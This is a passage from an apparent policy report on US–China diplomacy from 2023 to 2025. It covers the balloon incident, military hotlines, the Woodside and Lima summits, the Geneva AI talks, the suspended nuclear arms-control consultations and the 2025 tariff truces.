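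The official reasons for cancelling the trip are hard to separate from the political ones. An American official told Lee that the administration began to reconsider the trip on Wednesday, before the public knew about the balloon. But other accounts suggest that the White House had hoped to keep the balloon quiet to protect the visit. The Pentagon also thought the balloon could add little to what China's satellites already collected. Blinken dropped the trip within a day of the Pentagon's announcement, so publicity was probably the deciding factor.

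Both governments left room to reschedule. Blinken told Wang Yi, by then the Communist Party's top foreign-policy official, that he would come "at the earliest opportunity when conditions allow". Beijing responded mildly, pointing out that neither side had announced a visit. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said of the American decision, "we respect that" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on US Annoucement of the Postponement*, 2023).

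### What the balloon collected

On February 9 the Biden administration said the balloon could intercept communications and belonged to a military programme that had flown balloons over more than 40 countries. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. says China balloon could collect intelligence signals* (2023) reported that the evidence included pictures from American U-2 spy planes. In April unnamed officials told NBC News that the balloon had gathered signals from military bases and sent them to China, but the Pentagon would not confirm this.

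In late June, the Pentagon's spokesman, Brigadier General Patrick Ryder, said the balloon "did not collect while it was transiting the United States". Officials had already said it did not transmit data to Beijing. Ryder added that the military had taken steps to limit what the balloon could gather, so China may still have meant it to collect intelligence. Media reports cited by The Japan Times (2023) said investigators also found American-made, off-the-shelf parts alongside Chinese equipment for taking photographs and video.

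Blinken had already visited Beijing when Ryder made his statement. The two governments had spent months repairing the damage from an intelligence operation that, the Pentagon assessed, had gathered nothing over the United States.

### A refused call and a sanctioned minister

Immediately after the F-22 shot down the balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between Lloyd Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. Five days later, Ely Ratner (2023), the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, told the Senate that "lines between our militaries are particularly important in moments like this".

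China's defence ministry publicly explained why it had rejected the US phone call, treating it as a courtesy that Washington had forfeited. Its spokesman, Tan Kefei, said that by attacking the airship, the United States had set "a very bad precedent" and "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for talks between the two armed forces, according to Caixin's *Beijing Rejects U.S. Phone Call to Thrash Out Balloon Spat* (2023).

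The dispute became more personal in March, when Wei was replaced by Li Shangfu, who had been under American sanctions since 2018 over Russian weapons. In early May Austin invited Li to meet at the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, and Beijing declined. American officials said the sanctions did not prevent the two from meeting. That was legally correct, but it didn't address China's objection that Washington was asking to meet a minister it was punishing.

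At a summit in Hiroshima in May, Biden suggested that lifting the sanctions was under negotiation, but State Department spokesman Matthew Miller denied it the next day, as VOA reported. In Singapore, Austin and Li shook hands at the opening dinner but did not meet formally. Tan said that military contact "has not been suspended" but that dialogue needed "principle and bottom line", according to Asia News Network (2023).

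The sanctions cannot fully explain China's refusals, because Wei was not under sanctions when Beijing turned down the February call. But they gave Beijing a demand it could make publicly and Biden would have found embarrassing to meet. Neither side gave in. Li disappeared from public view late that summer, and China dismissed him in October amid signs of a corruption investigation. After that, the sanctions were no longer an obstacle to a ministers' meeting.

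### Clearing the way, February to May

Blinken met Wang at a security conference in Munich later in February, but they mainly traded accusations. Blinken called the balloon an "irresponsible act", and Wang said the American reaction had damaged relations. Blinken had told an interviewer that he would go to Beijing only when China showed "that it wants to engage in a responsible manner".

The State Department was already trying privately to limit the damage. Reuters' *Why the US delayed China sanctions after shooting down a spy balloon*, based on internal emails and accounts from four officials, describes how the department held back measures unrelated to the balloon. On February 6 Rick Waters, who ran its China office, told his staff to "push non-balloon actions to the right", meaning to postpone them. The delayed measures included sanctions on Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs,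 a mostly Muslim minority, and tighter export rules for Huawei. Penalties tied to the balloon went ahead, and on February 10 Washington restricted exports to six Chinese companies.

In late March, Waters told staff that the department would "move on". Beijing asked that the FBI not publish its findings on the wreckage. A Chinese official told Reuters that a new Blinken visit would be more likely if Washington let the matter drop. Officials had expected the FBI's report in mid-April, but it had not appeared when Reuters published its account in May.

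Craig Singleton, a China specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said this restraint "strengthens China's hand". The administration denied that it was trading anything, and an official said in the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2023) that "We don't see dialogue as something that you get through concessions". But Singleton had a point, because the delays to sanctions that Beijing was getting in return for agreeing to meet were a concession in practice, though a temporary one.

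That official was describing a meeting in Vienna on May 10 and 11 between Wang and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. They talked for more than eight hours, though interpretation took up about half of that time. The previous meeting in the advisers' channel was in Luxembourg in June 2022, before Pelosi's visit. The official called the channel a low-profile way to handle difficult subjects and said that the two sides often found it easier to meet in a third country.

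Sullivan and Wang first had to settle whether both governments would stop treating the balloon as a reason not to meet, and they did not set a date for Blinken's visit. The American official said both sides recognised that the "unfortunate incident" had caused "a bit of pause in engagement". China's account described talks on how to "remove obstacles" and keep relations from deteriorating. Ten days later, in Hiroshima, Biden called it a "silly balloon" and predicted a thaw "very shortly", according to Bloomberg's *Biden Says US-China Relations Set to Improve 'Very Shortly'*.

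### Four visits to Beijing

Daniel Kritenbrink, then the State Department's top official for East Asia, went to Beijing in early June to prepare for Blinken's trip. He had made similar preparations in December, before the balloon. Four senior Americans then visited China over the summer.

| Visitor | Dates in 2023 | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Antony Blinken, secretary of state | June 18–19 | Working groups on regional and maritime issues; a plan for a working group on fentanyl |
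| Janet Yellen, treasury secretary | July 6–9 | Direct talks with China's new economic leaders; no major agreement |
| John Kerry, climate envoy | Mid-July | First formal climate talks since November 2022 |
| Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary | From August 27 | A working group on business disputes; regular exchanges of information on export controls |

Blinken had to go first because his visit dealt with the overall relationship. He spent 12 hours in meetings, including seven and a half with the foreign minister, Qin Gang. He told Xi that Biden stood by the assurances he had given in Bali, including that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence or seek a new Cold War. Wang was harsher and demanded that Washington lift its sanctions and stop suppressing Chinese technology. Blinken also asked for military talks to resume, but the Chinese refused and again told him to lift the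 sanctions on Li first.

Once Blinken and Xi had met, other American officials could take up narrower subjects without defending the whole of American policy. Yellen told her hosts that the United States wanted to diversify its sources of supply, not cut economic ties. They complained about tariffs and export controls. Kerry's task was to restart the climate talks before the next United Nations climate summit, in Dubai. China's state news agency, Xinhua, still rejected keeping climate separate from other disputes, but Chinese officials negotiated with him anyway.

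Raimondo had the most awkward job, because her department both promotes American exports and restricts them. Shortly before her trip, it removed 27 Chinese organisations from a list of buyers it had been unable to check. In Beijing she agreed to exchange information about how export controls worked, but not to negotiate over them. This arrangement let the Chinese raise their complaints and allowed her to tell critics at home that she had made no concessions.

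Washington revived many of the delayed penalties during the visits. On June 23, four days after Blinken left Beijing, the Justice Department announced charges against four Chinese companies and eight people over fentanyl ingredients. In August, Biden restricted some American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI. Beijing protested, but the visits continued. By then both governments were preparing for a meeting between Biden and Xi.

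### What the leaders agreed at Woodside

Xi skipped the G20 summit in New Delhi in September. That left the November summit of Pacific economies in San Francisco as the obvious place to meet Biden, and both governments were visibly working towards a meeting there from early September, according to Gupta (2024) in *US-China Relations*. Sullivan and Wang met again in Malta on September 16 and 17. In late October, Chinese reports indicated that the Pentagon would send an official to a defence conference hosted by China, an early sign that military contact might resume.

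Beijing still waited until the last moment to confirm that Xi would attend. Speakers at *APEC 2023*, an event held by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributed the delay partly to fear of a new American penalty. If Washington had announced one after Xi accepted, he would have had to choose between cancelling and looking weak.

Biden and Xi met for four hours on November 15 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco. They restored the defence policy talks, the military maritime talks and calls between theatre commanders, the three military channels that China had cancelled in August 2022. They also agreed to resume high-level military communication. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), the account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, adds that the military talks would resume "on the basis of equality and respect". This wording let Beijing present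 the resumption as a correction of American behaviour.

The leaders resumed cooperation on drugs and set up the working group that Blinken had discussed in June. In return, the US Commerce Department removed a forensic institute run by the Chinese police from its export blacklist the day after the summit. China had long complained about the listing. The leaders had less to settle on climate at Woodside because Kerry and Xie Zhenhua had already negotiated the Sunnylands Statement, which committed the two governments to start the delayed Glasgow working group.

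The main new channel was for AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between the two governments. China's account mentions the talks but doesn't say they would be about risk. Neither government announced an agenda or a date, and analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement "a modest deliverable". The first meeting took place in May 2024.

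Neither leader had changed position on Taiwan, the subject that caused the 2022 suspensions. Xi asked Biden to stop arming Taiwan, and Biden asked Xi to restrain his forces around the island. The American account omits repatriation and legal assistance in criminal cases, two of the forms of cooperation China suspended in 2022.

### Who may answer the telephone

After the summit, Biden told reporters that either leader could now "pick up the phone, call directly, and we'd be heard immediately" (Selina Wang, 2023, *Biden-Xi summit*). The two countries already had working hotlines in February 2023, but China's defence ministry issued a statement rejecting Austin's request for a call. Beijing had not cut off all contact with Washington, since Blinken had spoken to Wang Yi about the balloon the day before the shoot-down.

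China's leaders were therefore letting diplomats talk but not defence ministers. A hotline is useful only if the other side's political leaders let someone answer it, and a defence official who answered without their approval would be taking a serious personal risk. Mara Karlin, a Pentagon official, contrasted China's refusals with American efforts to manage the risk of escalation with Russia even after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to George Washington University.

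Military contacts resumed after Woodside, and Newsweek credited this to the agreement between Biden and Xi. In December 2023, General Charles Q. Brown, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to his Chinese counterpart. The two sides held their defence policy talks at the Pentagon on January 8 and 9, 2024. On April 16, Austin held a video call with Li's successor, Admiral Dong Jun, the first direct talks between the two countries' defence chiefs since November 2022.

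These were all scheduled conversations in a calm period, so they are weak evidence that a Chinese officer would answer in the first hours after a collision. Isaac Kardon, one of the Carnegie analysts, thought the two countries' positions on the seas and airspace around China had hardened so much that another accident like the EP-3 collision would be "nearly impossible to deescalate".

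## 2024: the first official AI talks and the suspended arms-control talks

US and Chinese officials also met in Washington on November 6, 2023, for their first consultations on nuclear arms control in five years, as VOA noted. Nine days later, Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to start talks on AI. The two sides held only one round of each. China suspended the arms-control consultations in July 2024, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Neither government suspended the AI talks, but the second round never took place.

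### A day in Geneva

The AI meeting took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American delegation was led by Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. They brought officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on chips.

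Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to China's account as translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The delegation included officials from the science, industry and economic planning ministries, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign-affairs office.

The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, as China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported. Each government published its own account, and China's appeared in English in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

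| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The discussion | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Governing AI | Build global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy systems | Give the United Nations the main role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American "restrictions and repression" of Chinese AI |
| What next | Keep lines of communication open on AI risk | Carry out what the leaders agreed in San Francisco |

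Each side left the other's complaint out of its account, and neither gave a date for another meeting.

Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In the same article, Jake Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He thought they found extreme risks "a bit abstract" because China was concentrating on using AI in its economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and also attended, doubted that China was as uninterested in the most advanced systems as it claimed.

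American officials mostly blame the choice of delegates. Rush Doshi, a former Biden official, said Beijing sent its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. Singer (2026) similarly writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Washington brought technical experts while Beijing brought foreign-policy officials who wanted export controls lifted.

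This is only partly fair. The White House's own list of Chinese participants includes the ministries that oversee science and industry, so Beijing did send people from technical agencies. But a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States led them. Geopolitechs took this as a sign that Beijing was treating AI, like climate change, as one part of its relationship with Washington. If so, Beijing could suspend the AI talks over an unrelated dispute, as it had suspended the climate talks in 2022.

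Export controls were also relevant to the AI talks. But as Singer notes, the Biden administration would not relax its controls on chips in exchange for promises about safety, so the Americans had nothing to offer on the issue that mattered most to the Chinese.

Chinese experts had their own objections to the American agenda. In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a participant in unofficial talks reports that some asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead the discussion of AI safety. Some Chinese observers also suspected that Washington proposes guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on restrictions when it is large.

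### Why there was no second round

The dates do not support the idea that the quarrel over Taiwan, which stopped the arms-control consultations on July 17, also held up a second round of AI talks. Six weeks later, Sullivan met Wang Yi in Beijing, and they agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", Xinhua (2024) reported. Sullivan also told journalists that the two sides were working towards one, according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). The two also agreed at the meeting to arrange a video call between theatre commanders. That call took place in September, but the AI talks still had no date.

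Trump won the presidential election in November. RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, had warned just after the Geneva meeting that a Trump administration might end the talks. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue the talks, but that it did not seem very interested and took a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI. Trump's officials still discussed AI with China in 2025, but mainly in arguments over chips and computing power.

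The election therefore explains why there was no meeting in 2025. It does not fully explain why there was none in the eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration, when Biden's officials still wanted a second round. The lack of substance in the talks explains that gap better. Many on the American side had come home dissatisfied. Sullivan thought Xi and Wang were sincere about the need for talks but saw them as "a longer-term process". In November 2024 the United States gathered government AI safety institutes from several countries in San Francisco and did not invite China.

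Still, the first round had taken six months to arrange after Woodside. At the same pace, a second round agreed in late August would have taken place in February 2025, a month after Biden left office. The disappointing first meeting probably made both governments slow to plan another, and the change of president then ended the effort. Because no meeting was scheduled and there was no agreement to carry out, Trump could let the channel lapse without cancelling or announcing anything, and Beijing had no decision to protest.

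### One round on nuclear weapons

The two sides also came to the arms-control consultations wanting different things. Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's director-general for arms control, met Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, writes that the Americans hoped China would be more open about its present and future nuclear forces. A senior American official complained afterwards that they had learned nothing new. The Chinese saw no sign that Washington would give up "strategic competition" with them.

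China proposed its own treaty, in which nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Pranay Vaddi, an arms-control official at the White House, said in 2024 that the United States would not "shy away" from discussing it, according to Arms Control Today's *Biden Arms Policy Stays Course Despite Buildup*. The two governments never held the meeting where they might have discussed it.

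In January 2024 a White House official urged Beijing to respond to "some of our more substantive ideas on risk reduction", according to the Inquirer's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US*. By July American officials were complaining publicly that China would not agree to another round of talks. On July 17 a reporter from a Chinese state news agency asked the foreign ministry about those complaints, and the spokesman, Lin Jian, used the question to announce the suspension.

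Lin said that Washington had kept selling arms to Taiwan despite China's repeated protests and had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations. He said China had therefore decided to "hold off" on a new round and that the United States was entirely responsible. He left open a return to talks if Washington would "respect China's core interests and create necessary conditions for dialogue". The full exchange is in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024).

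The sales were small by the standards of 2008–2011, when single packages were worth around $6 billion. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists four that Washington had announced since the November meeting:

- **December 2023:** $300 million of military electronics and support.
- **February 2024:** another $75 million of the same.
- **June 5:** $300 million of spare parts for F-16 fighters.
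- **June 18:** $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking a target.

Congress had also set aside $2 billion in April to help Taiwan pay for weapons.

State Department spokesman Matthew Miller replied that tying nuclear talks to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability" and "increases the risk of arms race dynamics". He said the United States was still willing to work on concrete ways to reduce risk. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reports that the department also accused China of following the lead of Russia, which had refused to discuss arms control because of other disputes with Washington. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *US 'shifts blame' after damaging political atmosphere for arms control talks* (2024) said Washington had spoiled the atmosphere and was shifting the blame.

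### Whether Beijing wanted to leave anyway

Several analysts doubt that China wanted the arms-control talks it suspended. The American defence of keeping the issues separate assumes that it did, and that it gave them up in protest. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, argues that China is racing for nuclear parity and does not want to negotiate limits while it is behind (Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*). If he is right, promising to be open about its arsenal would have hurt China, and suspending the talks meant it no longer had to keep refusing to do so.

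Kulacki is more cautious. He notes that Lin had complained of American actions besides the arms sales, and takes these to include tariffs, technology restrictions and military activity near China. He also reports that at an unofficial meeting of nuclear experts in Shanghai, four months after the official round, a long-standing Chinese participant said he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone. Kulacki thinks such opinions reached China's leaders and influenced their decision. But the Chinese experts at the meeting told the Americans that Beijing was not seeking parity in numbers, which contradicts Kimmel's explanation if they were well informed and candid.

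The timing supports the sceptics. When the White House asked for a response in January, Washington had announced only the first of the four sales. China also kept up the military talks it had restored after Woodside, and in August it agreed to plan more AI talks, though the arms sales had presumably soured the atmosphere for those too. Most likely, Beijing had little interest in a second round of arms-control talks and cited Taiwan so that it could blame Washington for its refusal.

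That does not make the link to Taiwan entirely a pretext. China had also halted talks on weapons proliferation or arms control after the larger sales of 2008 and 2010. Whatever its mix of motives, China publicly suspended the arms-control talks over sales that included aircraft parts, despite the danger of nuclear war. There is no reason to expect Beijing to automatically exempt talks on catastrophic AI risks from suspension either.

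### An agreement in Lima, a refusal in Vientiane

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed that both countries should be careful in developing military AI. China's official summary also included the point on nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn.

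It was the first time the two countries had said this together. A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently declined to endorse a similar commitment at a conference in Seoul. He would not explain the change, saying only that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

The Lima statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China had to disagree openly with Russia to accept the statement.

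The two leaders also affirmed in Lima that their military channels should continue. Three days later, a senior American defence official told reporters in Vientiane, Laos, that China's defence minister, Dong Jun, had declined to meet Lloyd Austin at a gathering of Asian defence ministers. The official said China had cited arms sales to Taiwan, but doubted that this was the real reason. Robertson reports that in late October Washington had approved selling Taiwan radars and air-defence systems worth nearly $2 billion.

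Xi had met Biden after those same arms sales, so the sales had not made contact impossible. Beijing had much less to lose by refusing Austin, who had about two months left in office and had already met Dong in Singapore at the end of May. American officials conceded that the ministers' meetings achieved little in themselves. The refusal let Beijing show its anger over the weapons without spoiling Xi's summit.

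### Why the leaders could agree when their officials could not meet

The sentence on nuclear weapons required much less of China than the suspended consultations did. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them, from risk reduction, which covers ways of avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. The Lima statement is a form of risk reduction. It did not require China to reveal anything about its arsenal, accept inspections or attend another meeting.

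*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the statement on human control of nuclear weapons as two parallel declarations. Each country had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, and MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the governments negotiated only when and in what setting to say so. If that is right, a year of diplomacy produced a joint announcement of something both sides already intended to do. Sullivan accepted that nobody had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he thought it dangerous that the two countries could agree on almost nothing about AI or nuclear weapons.

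Officials also had other channels for preparing the text. Sullivan and Wang had spent much of two days together in August, and Kimmel mentions a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. A summit gives both governments a reason to finish such work, since leaders want something to announce. Xi could also approve the sentence without withdrawing what his foreign ministry had said about arms control in July.

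Turning the statement into working rules would be harder without regular talks. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not how far AI may help detect an attack, pass on orders or advise the person deciding. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He wants the two countries to agree on more detailed methods of assessing and controlling the risks.

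In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement. "No, obviously not," he said. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

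## 2025: the tariff escalation and the truces from Geneva to Busan

Trump began his second term on January 20, 2025, and announced a new tariff on Chinese goods 12 days later. By mid-April both countries' tariffs were above 100 percent. Their economic ministers then held five rounds of talks in less than six months before Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea. Meanwhile, climate and AI talks lapsed, military talks continued at a low level, and China could now trade cooperation on fentanyl for lower tariffs.

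### From 10 to 145 percent

Trump imposed the tariffs under a law that lets a president regulate imports during a declared emergency. He declared one emergency over the supply of fentanyl and another over the US trade deficit, so Chinese goods faced two tariffs added together. The trade-deficit tariff, known as the "reciprocal" tariff, applied to most of the world at different rates. The steps below come from *Presidential 2025 Tariff Actions* (Hammond and Burkhart, 2026), a record prepared for Congress, and the World Economic Forum's *US-China Trade Policy Timeline 2025*, which draws on research by the Peterson Institute for International Economics.

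| Announced in 2025 | US step | Total new US tariff | China's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | 10% fentanyl tariff | 10% | 10–15% on selected US goods from February 10 |
| March 3 | Fentanyl tariff doubled to 20% | 20% | 10–15% on more US goods, mainly farm products, from March 10 |
| April 2 | 34% reciprocal tariff | 54% | 34%, announced April 4 |
| April 8 | Reciprocal tariff up to 84% | 104% | 84%, announced April 9 |
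| April 9 | Reciprocal tariff up to 125% | 145% | 125% from April 12 |

China's 125 percent tariff was added to its February and March tariffs, so some American farm goods faced tariffs of as much as 140 percent. Beijing also restricted exports of certain minerals, blacklisted American companies and banned imports of gene sequencers made by one of them, Illumina. It said it would ignore any further American increases, because US goods could no longer sell in China at those rates.

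At the peak rate, an American shop buying a $100 suitcase from a Chinese factory would owe $145 in new tariffs, raising its cost to $245 before shipping and older duties. If the 25 percent tariff from the first trade war also applied, the cost would be $270. A shop that used to sell the suitcase for $180 would have to charge $325, about 80 percent more, to pass on the new tariffs alone. Many importers stopped ordering. Newsday (2025) described the tariffs as amounting to a trade embargo, though on April 11 Trump exempted some computer chips and consumer electronics from the reciprocal tariff.

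### Geneva: a truce on tariffs

Both governments wanted relief from the tariffs, but neither wanted to look as if it had asked for it. On May 7 China's commerce ministry said senior American officials had repeatedly signalled that they wanted to talk. It said China had agreed after considering its own interests, the world's expectations and appeals from American businesses and consumers, according to GMT8 Press' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Reporters' Questions* (2025).

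Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side in Geneva, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side. In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), dated May 12, each country agreed to remove 91 percentage points of its 125 percent tariff, suspend 24 for 90 days and keep 10. The United States kept its 20 percent fentanyl tariff, so its new tariffs totaled 30 percent.

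The statement also set up a channel for economic talks and named He, Bessent and Greer as the representatives. They could meet in either country or a third one, and they held all five ministerial rounds that year in third countries.

The truce was under strain within three weeks. China had promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff retaliation it had imposed since April 2, including controls on rare earths. On May 30 Greer accused Beijing of "slow rolling their compliance", as Fortune (2025) reported. The Irish Times' *China accuses US of violating trade deal, vows firm response* (2025) lists Beijing's own complaints, which included new American guidance on AI chips, limits on sales of chip-design software and a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas.

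The text of the Geneva statement favored Washington, since it contained no American promise to hold back export controls or visa restrictions. But Beijing had good reason to object to new penalties from a government that had just agreed to a truce. Bessent said the talks had stalled and suggested that the presidents might need to speak. They spoke on June 5, for the first time since January 17.

### London: export controls enter the bargain

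Four days later the negotiators met at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London. He Lifeng brought the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Bessent and Greer were joined by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, whose department runs the American export controls and could now offer to ease some of them in exchange for Chinese concessions.

After two days the two sides announced a framework for carrying out the Geneva agreement. Lutnick said the United States would ease its measures as China approved export licences for rare earths. On June 27 China's commerce ministry said the two governments had confirmed the details (Hubenko, 2025, *China and US confirm agreement on trade framework*). According to Fudan University, American companies were then allowed to resume exporting chip-design software, ethane and aircraft engines to China.

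Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thought Washington had conceded a lot to restore an agreement it already had. She told Lawless and Moritsugu (2025), in *U.S. and China agree on framework to resolve trade dispute*, that the disputes had used up 30 of the truce's 90 days. She also called it unprecedented for the United States to negotiate over its export controls, and said this had "opened a door" for China to raise them in future talks. In 2023, Gina Raimondo had agreed only to exchange information about the controls.

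### Stockholm and Madrid: an extension and an app

With the truce due to end on August 12, He, Bessent and Greer met in Stockholm on July 28 and 29. Bloomberg Government's *US, China Talks in Stockholm Aim for Trade Truce Extension* (2025) reported that the agenda also covered the fentanyl tariff and China's purchases of Russian and Iranian oil. The negotiators agreed to seek an extension, but American officials said Trump would decide, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). On August 11, Trump extended the truce by 90 days, to November 10. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) repeated the Geneva tariff terms and added no new ones.

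Greer said that despite tensions, meeting regularly "gives us a good footing for these negotiations", according to Value the Markets' *US and China agree to work on extending the tariff pause deadline*.

The fourth round, in Madrid on September 14 and 15, dealt mainly with TikTok. An American law required the video app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's US business or accept a ban. Trump had repeatedly postponed enforcing the law, and the latest deadline was September 17. Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng again led the talks. At a press briefing, Li and Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of China's internet regulator, announced a "basic framework consensus" on TikTok, investment barriers and wider economic cooperation (Xing and Wang, 2025, *China, US reach basic consensus on TikTok*). Bessent expected another round within weeks, and both governments were planning for a possible summit,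 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

### The affiliates rule and the October threat

Two weeks after Madrid, the US Commerce Department greatly widened its export blacklists. American companies generally need a licence to supply controlled goods to a company on its Entity List, and the department usually refuses one. The restrictions had applied only to companies the department named, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary. The affiliates rule of September 29 extended them to any company at least half owned by one or more listed companies. For example, it covered a chip designer owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) says the rule closed "a significant loophole" and took effect immediately, with some exceptions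 for up to 60 days.

The rule has a sound rationale, because a blacklist does not restrict much if a company can avoid it by setting up a subsidiary. But it came during a truce, and Beijing considered it a hostile act. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said the rule affected thousands of Chinese companies and was one of a "string of new restrictive measures" that Washington had introduced in the 20 days after the Madrid talks. The ministry also complained about American fees on Chinese ships, due to start on October 14, and announced its own fees on American-linked ships.

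On October 9 China announced sweeping new controls on rare-earth exports. The next day Trump threatened to add a 100 percent tariff from November 1, which would have raised the total from 30 to 130 percent, and to restrict exports of critical software. He also wrote that he no longer saw a reason to meet Xi in South Korea. Beijing answered that it did not want a tariff war but was "not afraid of one" (Moritsugu 2025).

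The two governments then disagreed over whether China had given Washington advance notice of its rare-earth rules. Greer told Fox News that Washington had learned of them from public sources and immediately asked for a call, which the Chinese "deferred". China's commerce ministry replied that it had notified Washington beforehand through a separate channel on export controls, but it did not deny deferring the call. *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"*, an article in the Chinese policy newsletter Pekingnology, raised the question of whether the American officials who received the notice had failed to tell Greer.

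Even so, the silence was short, and officials from both sides met on October 13, four days after Beijing announced the rules. After the balloon incident in 2023, the two defence ministers did not speak for months. Contact probably resumed faster in October because Trump had set a date for the new tariff, and Beijing could avoid it only by negotiating.

### Kuala Lumpur and Busan

A video call between He, Bessent and Greer led to a fifth round in Kuala Lumpur on October 25 and 26, where the ministers settled most of the terms. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach basic consensuses on arrangements to address respective trade concerns* (2025) lists the subjects as shipping fees, the reciprocal tariffs, export controls, farm trade, and the fentanyl tariff together with police cooperation. Trump and Xi met in Busan on October 30, their first in-person meeting since Osaka in 2019.

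Hammond and Burkhart found no joint text of the agreement. The White House published its own version in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), and MOFCOM published another in a statement.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl tariff | Washington lowers it by 10 points | Washington removes "the 10-percent" fentanyl tariff |
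| Reciprocal tariffs | Higher rate suspended until November 10, 2026; 10% stays | 24% suspended for another year |
| Affiliates rule | Suspended for one year | The same |
| China's October 9 export controls | Suspended, with general licences that in effect end controls dating from 2023 | Suspended for one year |
| Shipping | Washington suspends its measures for one year; China removes its retaliation | Each side suspends its measures for one year |
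| Farm goods | China buys 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025, then 25 million a year until 2028 | Agreement on expanding trade, with no amounts |
| Fentanyl | China stops shipping certain chemicals to North America | Agreement on anti-drug cooperation, with no details |

The Chinese account's wording on the fentanyl tariff could mislead someone who read only that account. The tariff had been 20 percent, so 10 percent remained after the cut took effect on November 10. With the 10 percent reciprocal tariff, the new American tariffs came to 20 percent, and the suitcase cost $120. The White House also described some Chinese concessions as lasting, while Beijing described them as temporary, which gave each side grounds to later accuse the other of breaking the deal.

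Busan also confirmed Cutler's prediction about export controls. China's commerce ministry presented the US suspension of the affiliates rule and China's suspension of its own October 9 controls as a pair. Washington had justified the rule on national security grounds, but within five weeks of announcing it had agreed to suspend it for trade relief. Beijing had learned that it could make American export controls negotiable by restricting something American factories needed.

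The tariff truce was due to last until November 10, 2026. By February that year, the Supreme Court had ruled against the emergency tariffs, and China Briefing marked both the fentanyl and reciprocal tariffs on China as void.

### Fentanyl, military, climate and AI channels

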